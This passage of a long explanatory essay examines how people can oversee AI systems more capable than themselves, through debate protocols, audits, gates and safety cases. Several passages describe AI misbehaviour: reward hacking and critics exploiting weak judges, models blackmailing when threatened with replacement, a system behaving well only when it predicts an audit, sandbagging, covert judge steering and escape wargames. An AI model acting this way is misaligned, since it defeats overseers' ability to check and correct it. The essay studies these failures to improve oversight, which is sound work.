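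Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust arguments that are either short enough for someone to search for a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience but unable to set out steps that a layperson could check.

The debaters could write out the whole argument in terms people understand, so the critic could search all of it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own calculation is short.

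### Betting on where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design that removes the need to find the flaw. The proposer breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic estimates how likely each is to be true. The proposer then picks one of these claims and labels the critic's estimate too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The proposer gains if its label was right and loses if it was wrong.

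In a simplified version, the critic could give each of the 200 steps a 99.5 per cent chance of being correct. If the proposer says this is too low for some step, it gains 0.005 if the step is correct and loses 0.995 if it is not. Across 199 correct steps and one wrong one, the gains and losses cancel, so a proposer that doesn't know where the flaw is can't gain by hiding it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that an honest critic can limit a dishonest proposer's average winnings without much more computing power than the proposer has. But the computing power required grows more than eightfold with each extra claim in a round, so the proposer has to split its argument into rounds of a few claims each.

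Completeness, the guarantee that an honest proposer can win, needs two further assumptions. The proposer must be able to answer every smaller question its argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot greatly change the conclusion.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Even if a sixth of all the studies were worthless, the remaining favourable ones would still make up at least half of the original total, so the conclusion doesn't depend on any one study. A 200-step argument that fails if any step fails is much less stable. Such an argument gets little credit under this method even if every step is correct, because the method can't distinguish it from one with a hidden flaw.

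The company could therefore expect to miss some good plans, but it could still approve a plan to close the line if load records, weather data and maintenance logs each separately supported it. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects this guarantee, because the main theorem in an earlier preprint had defined stability incorrectly.

### Steering a judge with true statements

The engineers might reach the right verdict but also form beliefs that one of the systems had an incentive to encourage. Suppose the proposer could win the argument about the hospital with any of ten true pieces of evidence, and it picks three that also show operators misreading their instruments. The engineers correctly approve the plan, but they also become more willing to let the system run without operators.

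Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this freedom mathematically. In their model, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge allows each a small margin of error. The debater can nudge the reports within this margin to convey information about a matter unrelated to the question, without affecting who wins. Each report conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

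The paper's partial remedy makes the opponent look for nudges that persist across several rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy studied in the paper. The paper measures how much information a transcript contains, so it doesn't show how much the transcript would sway a real person. It does show that guaranteeing correct verdicts doesn't guarantee the judge's independence.

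### What happened when researchers tried it

The experiments before 2025 used much weaker models and are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about a story that they could quote but the judge could not read. AI judges answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 48 per cent without help, and human judges answered 88 per cent correctly, compared with 60 per cent. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judges could see the same material as the debaters, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

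Some of the benefit that Khan's team found may therefore have come from supplying evidence the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic also helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows how the judge's score changed when it heard the critic as well as the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

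| Task | Debater, and share of problems it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
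| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support this explanation but not establish it.

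A critic may matter more when the judge's verdicts train the system, because the system then gradually learns to give answers that the judge wrongly accepts (reward hacking). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to measure the results.

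Without a critic, the system earned increasing rewards while the judge's verdicts became less accurate. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The system's best score on new problems was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when the team trained the system on the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45 per cent of what the team lost by relying on the judge.

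The critic also learnt to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think systems trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the system's answers improved but its critic learnt to win with spurious objections.

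*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested AI debate with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 non-experts chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers did not help.

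This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but 57.6 per cent is not far above chance. If the judges were equally good at accepting true statements and rejecting false ones, their *h* − *f* would be about 0.15, the same as for the grid operators who read persuasive explanations. Groups did better, and weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement on those, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

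AI judges benefited from debate less consistently than human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models started out knowing far more about the topics than the human judges, so they had less to gain. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

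### When the system pulls further ahead

None of these experiments shows how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They rated the models with Elo scores, which are normally used to rank chess players. Players with equal scores each win half their games, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent.

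From curves fitted to the results, the team calculated how often overseers would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of them in general ability:

- Debate, 51.7 per cent. A judge decides which of two debaters is right. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them.
- Mafia, 13.5 per cent. Five villagers try to work out which sixth player is secretly eliminating them. Both sides improved with general ability, the villagers somewhat faster.
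- Backdoor code, 10.0 per cent. One model hides a harmful function in a program that must still pass its tests, and another inspects the code. General ability helped the attacker more, mainly because stronger models produced more backdoors that worked. The working ones were no harder to spot.
- Wargames, 9.4 per cent. One model plays an AI system trying to escape from its company, a second tries to prevent it, and a third narrates what happens. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapers did not.

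The figures fall further against stronger systems. They are rough, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the measure of general ability came from users' votes on chatbot answers. Role-playing an escape is very different from attempting one, and the debate result assumes the debaters don't cooperate to deceive the judge. The differences between the games may be more reliable than the percentages. An overseer's ability to keep up seems to depend heavily on the task, and the company could choose tasks that favour the overseer.

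### Who checks the checkers?

If an AI system supervises a stronger one, people need some reason to trust the supervisor. Suppose the company delegates through a chain of ten systems, each instructing and checking the next, and each has a 95 per cent chance of preserving what the engineers intended. The chance that the whole chain preserves it is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, each system would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. This assumes that later systems can't repair earlier mistakes, which is plausible if they learn the engineers' wishes only from the system before them.

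In a chain, each overseer faces a system only slightly stronger than itself, but every step must succeed. Engels and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of success at each step. If the game is even between equally capable players, a single overseer stops a system 400 points ahead 9 per cent of the time, and adding an intermediate overseer halfway lowers this to 6 per cent. If the game favours overseers by 800 points, the intermediate overseer raises the figure from 91 to 94 per cent, and a third step brings no further gain. In these examples, a chain helps only where a single overseer already does well.

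The company could instead have several AI systems check the same orders. If three checkers each miss a tenth of the harmful orders and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one harmful order in 1,000. But if they always make the same mistakes, a tenth of the harmful orders will still get past all three.

The evidence suggests that current models share many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 errors that one AI grader had made with high confidence. A jury of three large language models, using the median of their verdicts, made 82 of the same errors. The researchers had picked cases that misled a confident grader, so models probably share errors less often in general. But across all the material, none of the juries was clearly more accurate than its best single member.

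AI checkers that agree with each other may still miss the same faults. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI judges looked for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut instead of the analysis the problem was meant to test. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26 per cent of the same 300 solutions and mostly agreed with each other, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46 per cent. The judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability, which are the problems the engineers would most need them to check.

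Starting with a trusted model would not stop the regress. The company could use a small model that people had tested for years to approve a stronger one, and then trust the stronger one to approve the next. But people could test the small model only on work they could judge themselves, so its good record is weak evidence about how it will judge work that neither it nor they can follow.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, end the regress with observed results instead of another checker. Several weak overseers score each action the strong system proposes, and also score a safe default, such as leaving a breaker alone. The more an action's scores differ from the default's, the larger the penalty it receives. A number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and changes after every action:

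λ(next) = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm the company will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 1 per cent, one harmful order raises λ as much as 99 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm settles at or below α, as long as the default is safe and enough caution always returns the system to it. In one test, weak overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned system that was editing software.

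The method doesn't require trust in any single overseer, but it does depend on someone noticing the harm. If an order weakens a transformer unnoticed and the transformer fails a year later, the method counts the order as harmless and becomes less cautious. The method also controls an average, so if ℓ is 1 for every harmful order, the collapse of the national network counts the same as one burnt-out transformer.

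### What AI companies do now

Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies do not publish everything they do, but people should not assume that debate or anything like it is protecting today's systems.

AI systems already read one another's work informally. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. These are two individuals' remarks rather than survey results. If a second copy does the checking, it is the checker most likely to miss the same errors as the first.

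A checker can sometimes learn more from a system's reasoning than from its output. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another AI system can read it for signs of trouble. This helps only while the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. If that continues, companies will have to rely more on checks that don't need readable reasoning. Debate is one such check. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge never saw the debaters' private reasoning.

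Companies also use AI systems to improve oversight. In August 2026 Anthropic published results on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that look for ways to make other AI systems do what people intend. Automated researchers might find better methods sooner than people would, but someone still has to show that a method works. Kenton and colleagues could do this because they had the correct answers to their mathematics problems. Nobody has correct answers for decisions that people can't judge, and an automated researcher might find a method that scores well on problems with known answers but fails on those decisions.

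### What people still contribute

People may still improve the results of an AI checker that is more accurate than they are overall. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared how well people and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The AI system was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI system 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

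The type of help people received also mattered. When they saw the search results and quotations that the AI system had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. When they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As people gained practice, the evidence gradually stopped helping them, and help that steered them more strongly towards an answer made them less accurate.

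If the grid system passed on the same share of its orders, its operators would receive about 290 a day. Eight operators could study those properly, whereas studying all 2,000 would take 50. But the operators would still miss any fault that the system didn't notice, as they did when it marked doubtful orders for them. The DeepMind study also took its correct answers from skilled human raters, so its result covers only questions that careful people can settle. People might do no better than the system on its uncertain cases if those cases were too hard for anyone.

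These operators pass the test of power if the company follows their decisions. Debate does not automatically give people that power. Irving and colleagues propose debate as a way to train systems, which can then answer questions without a debate. They also suggest that a model could learn to predict the human verdicts and replace most of the judges. The engineers would influence what the system learnt, but they could stop tonight's order only if the company also held debates before important decisions and acted on the verdicts.

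A good critic or a well-chosen set of evidence can improve discrimination by helping people recognise more bad decisions than they would alone. Experiments with people have found modest improvements, but these methods have not yet been tested on a system far more capable than its judges.

Independence is harder to secure. An engineer who finds the connector on a warehouse shelf has seen it for herself, but two AI systems chose what she would check. If both overlooked the new wing that the hospital opens next month, or neither had any reason to mention it, their debate would never address whether one line can supply the larger building. She might still learn about the wing by calling the hospital.

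## Can limits and audits replace judgement of each decision?

If its new wing lost power on a hot afternoon, the hospital's staff would also call the company to complain within minutes, without knowing anything about switching. People have long controlled experts by limiting what they may do, checking some of their work and reacting when someone reports harm. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, and legislators know less about medicines or aircraft than the agencies they supervise.

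Applied to AI, such limits and audits are verification criteria. People check the system's boundaries and the process around it, but do not review most individual decisions.

### How laypeople control experts

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work for violations. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to challenge the agency's decisions, and steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who rarely patrol may still supervise well. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, while people who have been harmed have a strong reason to complain.

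A fire alarm, which relies on complaints from the people affected, would have caught the plan that cut off the same village every winter, because the villagers would have noticed after a few cold nights. They would not need to understand the system to complain, so the alarm would still work if the system became more capable. But people must be able to notice the harm, connect it with the system and recover from it. A persuasive system that answers the complaints line might also convince callers to drop their complaints.

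Independent second opinions are harder to get from AI than from people. A patient can ask another surgeon who trained elsewhere and has nothing to gain from the operation. But copies of one AI model share the same faults, and models from different companies have made many of the same errors in tests.

An AI system can also make far more decisions than a person while a complaint is being investigated. If a hospital board takes four weeks to investigate a complaint, a surgeon who operates on five patients a week will treat 20 more in the meantime. In the same four weeks, the grid system would issue 56,000 orders, of which 560 would be harmful at the original rate of 1 per cent. The company would have to restrict the system as soon as a serious complaint arrived, before knowing whether it was justified.

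Liability and dismissal work partly through fear. A surgeon who might lose their licence takes care even when nobody is checking. An AI system has no licence or savings to lose, and in some experiments models threatened with replacement responded with blackmail. Sanctions can still influence the company that builds or runs the system, if they fall on someone who can improve it. A fine might improve the grid orders if it fell on the company that hired only one operator, but not if it fell on the operator. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a warning, from a legal analysis of Article 14, that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent.

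In other respects an AI system is easier to control than a surgeon. The company can copy it, put it through a simulated storm a thousand times with small changes, and keep a complete record of its orders. These advantages help less if the system behaves differently when people are testing it.

### Must a controller match what it controls?

A well-known result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to count against control by the weaker party. W. Ross Ashby derives it from a simple game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player, representing a disturbance, chooses a row of the table below. The controller sees the choice and picks a column, trying to get the outcome *a*.

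| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With all three responses, the controller can always get *a*. Without γ, it cannot get *a* when the other player chooses row 3. More generally, if no column contains the same outcome twice, a controller with *c* responses to *r* disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. With nine disturbances and three responses, there will be at least three different outcomes, however skilled the controller is.

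This is the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that passive protection removes. Measuring variety in logarithms turns Ashby's division into subtraction.

The law limits what an operator can control by only allowing or refusing. If the grid can develop eight faults that each need a different remedy, two responses still leave at least four possible outcomes, at most one of which the operator wants.

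*The Queen's Dilemma* takes the law to suggest fundamental limits on human control over more capable systems, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists it among the results that bear on whether people can control AI. *Requisite Variety*, an online essay, argues that the problem would remain even with an honest AI that spots every potential problem and asks people whenever it is unsure. As the system grows, it asks more varied questions, but people can think only so fast. They would eventually have to enhance their own minds or give up control. The essay calls this argument speculative and allows that the number of important decisions might stay roughly constant as the system grows, but says people would be extremely lucky if it did.

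Ashby's law of requisite variety is sound, but it doesn't show that a weaker party can't control a stronger one. Only disturbances that affect what the controller cares about count, and a more intelligent system need not produce more of them. The law also assumes that one response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Ashby sets aside cases that break this assumption because they make the controller's task too easy, but engineers can try to build systems that break it. For example, a switch that returns every breaker to local control has much the same effect whatever the system was doing when someone pressed it.

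Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell blunts many different blows, with a fencer, who must watch and parry each one. A person cannot counter each action of a system that is faster and has better judgement. But a shell's designer does not have to predict each blow, and a limiter that blocks any order above a line's rating protects the line in the same way. On this reading, the law rules out getting the best result by countering every disturbance individually, but the weaker party may still get an acceptable result with cruder protections.

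### The price of narrowing

People can also restrict the system until they can respond to whatever it may still do. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, such restrictions could also let reviewers focus on the decisions that could have the greatest impact. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which proposes controls for companies that use AI agents, describes a similar division of labour in which machines handle the variety of situations while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences.

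Suppose the power company lets its system choose only among 12 switching plans. Engineers have tested each plan and prepared a response in case it goes wrong. The system now issues 500 orders a day instead of 2,000, and none is harmful. If each sound order gains 1 unit and each harmful order loses 200, as before, the restricted system gains 500 units a day. Without the restriction, it would lose 2,020 units a day if 1 per cent of its orders were harmful, but gain about 1,600 if only 0.1 per cent were. The company is therefore better off with the restriction in the first case, but in the second it gives up more than two-thirds of the system's value.

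A small risk of disaster could reverse the second result. If an unrestricted order could collapse the national network and lose 2 million units, while the 12 plans could not, the company should choose the restricted system if it expects about one or more collapses every five years. A cautious company might well accept the lower income, because the rate of such disasters is hard to estimate.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how rules that keep a system in line with its owner's goals usually reduce what it can do in response to events. This restriction may matter most in an emergency. After a storm, the best way to restore power might be a combination of breakers that appears in none of the 12 plans, and the engineers would have to find it themselves or leave people without power.

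Companies that use AI agents face a commercial version of this problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their autonomy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests reducing the time lost waiting for approval by having the software track which actions depend on one another and delay only those that need the result of the action under review. While an operator considers an order for the hospital's line, the system could keep working on an unconnected district.

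### What a random audit can find

Limits don't determine how well the system behaves within them, but a random audit can provide some evidence. An operator who studies 40 of the day's 2,000 orders misses all 20 harmful ones on about two days in three. To reduce that chance below 5 per cent, the company must audit about 280 orders a day. Each harmful order then has an 86 per cent chance of escaping the audit, so the chance that all 20 escape is 0.86^20, or about 4.9 per cent. At 12 minutes an order, the company needs seven operators to audit that many.

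Even then, the auditors will find an average of only 2.8 of the 20. They will know that the system is unsafe, but most of the day's harm will still have happened. The audit protects customers only if the company acts on it, for example by returning the breakers to local control as soon as an auditor confirms one harmful order. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed to oversee AI agents, sets out the full chain, in which someone must be able to measure the condition that matters, observe it through the records, apply a decision rule to it and intervene.

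The company could keep auditing 40 orders a day. After eight days, it would have a better than 95 per cent chance of having found a harmful order, but the system would already have issued 160 of them. If the system issued only two harmful orders a day, reaching a 95 per cent chance would take 75 days, and the system would have issued 150 harmful orders. The totals are similar because each harmful order has a 2 per cent chance of being audited, so about 150 must occur before the chance of catching at least one reaches 95 per cent.

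The company might tolerate 150 minor faults while it learnt how reliable the system was, but not one collapse of the national network. If one of the 2,000 orders is catastrophic, a random audit of 40 has a 2 per cent chance of catching it, and an audit of 280 has a 14 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditors would have to study 1,900 orders before they took effect. Random audits therefore suit frequent, moderate harms, while rare disasters call for limits that apply to every order.

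An occasional audit is weaker still. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues from Ashby's law that a single audit is the wrong sort of control for a group of agents that continually produces new behaviour, though it presents this as an application of the law, not a proof. Chin and colleagues make the same point by comparing such an audit to a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.

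All these figures assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. That assumption can fail badly. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Suppose the grid system can predict nine out of ten audits and issues a sound order whenever it expects an audit. The chance that 280 audits find no harmful order then rises from about 5 to 75 per cent. If the system could predict every audit, the auditors would never find a harmful order, and their perfect record would not be evidence that its orders were sound.

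The company can prevent this by choosing orders to audit at random only after the system has issued them, from a record the system can't alter, so that nothing reveals which orders will be audited when the system acts. But the audit will usually come too late to stop a harmful order, and the auditors must still recognise the harm. If they recognise only half of the harmful orders they study, an audit of 280 orders misses the problem on nearly one day in four. Tests before release are harder to disguise, because the whole situation is artificial and a capable system may notice.

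### Approving the rules instead of each change

People could also apply their judgement to the standards that each decision must meet. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes this for software projects in which AI agents outperform the engineers responsible for them. People would approve the project's standing decisions and contracts, and automatic checks, or gates, would compare every change with them. A decision might record why a program stops retrying a failed request after a set number of attempts. A contract might specify which team owns an item of data and what unit it uses.

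The case for this rests on a simple model of outdated knowledge. Each change relies on *k* pieces of project knowledge, and each piece is stale with probability *s*, meaning that its source has changed since anyone last verified it. Agents make *r* changes a day, people review a share ρ of them, and a reviewer catches a change built on stale knowledge with probability *d*. The number that escape is

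*r* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*] × (1 − ρ*d*)

The table uses Gholinejad's illustrative values of 5 for *k*, 5 per cent for *s* and 80 per cent for *d*, and assumes that the team can review 40 changes a day. The gate catches 90 per cent of the changes that rest on stale knowledge. In the last row, regular checks of the knowledge also reduce *s* to 1 per cent.

| Changes per day | Method | Stale-built changes that escape |
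|---|---|---|
| 40 | People read every change | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | People read 40 changes | 445 |
| 2,000 | A gate checks every change | 45 |
| 2,000 | A gate, with fresher knowledge | 10 |

Not every change built on stale knowledge is wrong, so these figures overstate the number of errors. They show how little human reading achieves once agents produce far more than people can review. The result for the gate depends on an up-to-date record. If nobody has noticed that a rule is out of date, a change that follows it will pass. For example, if the power company approved a rule that the hospital needs only one supply line, the gate will keep approving orders that rely on that rule after the new wing opens.

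Gholinejad labels as opinion the proposal's central claim, that people can still judge the decisions and contracts because these are short, stable, approved by humans and far fewer than the changes. Gholinejad also labels as opinion the claims that people should keep the same authority however capable the agents become, and that a more capable agent will build a wrong change faster and defend it better. OSTEON, the tool that implements the proposal, comes from Gholinejad's organisation, and the paper reports no measurement of the tool's effect.

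The paper offers some evidence that project knowledge goes out of date. In a sample of 452 popular public code repositories, about 49 per cent had a file with project information for AI agents. Among the files that named locations in the repository, the median file had between 9.5 and 22 per cent that could not be found, depending on how one reads the references. A broken reference does not necessarily mislead an agent, so this is only a rough sign of stale knowledge.

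The number of decisions may also not stay small. Gholinejad wants every durable choice that agents rely on to be on record, so agents doing more ambitious work will need more decisions. Suppose a team can study 40 proposed decisions a day and needs one for every 50 changes. It can keep up with 2,000 changes a day, but 20,000 would require 400 decisions, and people would again approve most of them unread. Another problem is that the review may not be independent. In the current version of OSTEON, scripts perform some of the checks, but an AI agent reviews changes against the approved record, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote them.

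Still, the grid company's engineers have time to study a standing rule about hospitals and to ask the hospitals for their views. The engineers' choice is real as long as they can understand the rules, outsiders can challenge them, and the system can't bypass the gate.

### What safety cases and outside evaluators can establish

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Its readers do not have to judge each thing the system does, but they must be able to judge the argument and its evidence.

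In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation well enough to exploit it. Tests suggested that it could do neither reliably.

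*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside team's later attempt to find flaws in the argument. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. Their most important objection for control is that the safety case relied on human oversight that it had "asserted, not demonstrated".

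DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers replied that people have caused severe harm without stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

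The reviewers also doubted that oversight of an AI system would be as strong as oversight of a person. DeepMind's paper did not specify who would review the model's work, who could block it or how quickly they could intervene. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring software is no longer an independent safeguard if AI systems help to write it.

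The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model failed at these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They found that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same ability, noticing that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

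Larger test suites would help only up to a point. Barrett and colleagues note that safety-critical industries often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing a system from the outside cannot establish. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one order in a billion was catastrophic, the power company would need about 3 billion orders without a catastrophe, which would take more than 4,000 years at 2,000 orders a day.

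The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, or that DeepMind had no better oversight than it described. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research. They praised its clear structure, acknowledged that DeepMind had itself identified many of the weaknesses, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Publishing the case let outsiders find the weak premise, which is a good reason to publish such arguments.

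OpenAI applied the idea to an earlier stage in a September 2026 post on safety cases for training. A case made before training can't rely on tests of the finished model, so its evidence has to come from earlier models and from the arrangements around the training run, such as what the model can access and how quickly staff would notice a breakout. People can inspect some of those arrangements without being able to judge the model's work. OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so a claim of fast detection would need evidence from realistic drills.

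The same month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's report on the essay. Embedded evaluators could learn much that a published paper leaves out, such as whether staff ignore alerts or managers grant exceptions when a release is late. They could also check that the model a company releases is the one it tested, and choose at short notice what to examine, as comprehension auditors would.

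The evaluators' presence alone gives them no power over the company. They can warn outsiders if they are allowed to publish their findings, and they can stop the company from continuing if it needs their approval. Both powers depend on terms that the company may control. The evaluators also face the same capability gap as the company's staff, so they may confirm that nobody understands a result but be unable to tell whether it is safe.

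### A procedure that people follow and a procedure that works

It is much easier for an auditor to establish that people followed a procedure than to establish that the procedure prevents harm. The grid company's records might prove that seven operators opened 280 orders and spent 12 minutes on each, but they would not show whether the operators would have recognised a harmful order. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, the agent asked for permission first, as the procedure required, and most testers still approved the dangerous command.

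Evidence about the developer's process is still necessary. Barrett and colleagues argue that product tests can't justify releasing a system capable of severe harm unless the developer also controls changes, protects its test equipment and gives someone the authority to resist commercial pressure. A good test result for last month's switching program is little use if someone has changed the program since, so the company has to know which version it tested. It also has to know that neither a person nor the system itself interfered with the test.

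To test its audits, the company could plant harmful orders in a simulator or in the audit queue and count how many the auditors catch. This measures *h* directly, and planting sound orders that look suspicious would measure *f*. Even if the auditors catch all of 20 planted harmful orders, they could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. The company could test its other safeguards by filing a false complaint to see whether anyone responds, or by sending the limiter an order that it should block.

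Such tests cover only the faults that someone knows how to plant. The engineers can write an order that overloads a line in the next minute and see whether the auditors find it, but they can't write one whose harm depends on a chain of effects that only the system can foresee. If the system wrote one for them, they would have to rely on the system's assessment that the order was harmful.

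## Is a system under control if it serves human goals but no one can check it?

Even if only the grid system can predict that an order would cause harm, the order does no damage if the system never issues it. Suppose the system's decisions account for which homes have dialysis machines, how long a school can go without heating and what the council considers fair to outlying villages. The engineers can't confirm this, but the district gets the service its people would have chosen.

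Some philosophers think control depends partly on this kind of responsiveness to human reasons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) traces the idea to the problem that merely putting a person in the loop guarantees little when a system works far faster than people can. A criterion based on responsiveness seems able to survive any capability gap, because a more capable system can respond to more reasons.

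### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person has "guidance control" over an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a neighbour in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so their behaviour doesn't respond to a reason they accept. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's.

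Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive a condition for control from each half of the theory. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.

They take the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. One of their examples is an image classifier that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies, but did so by tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

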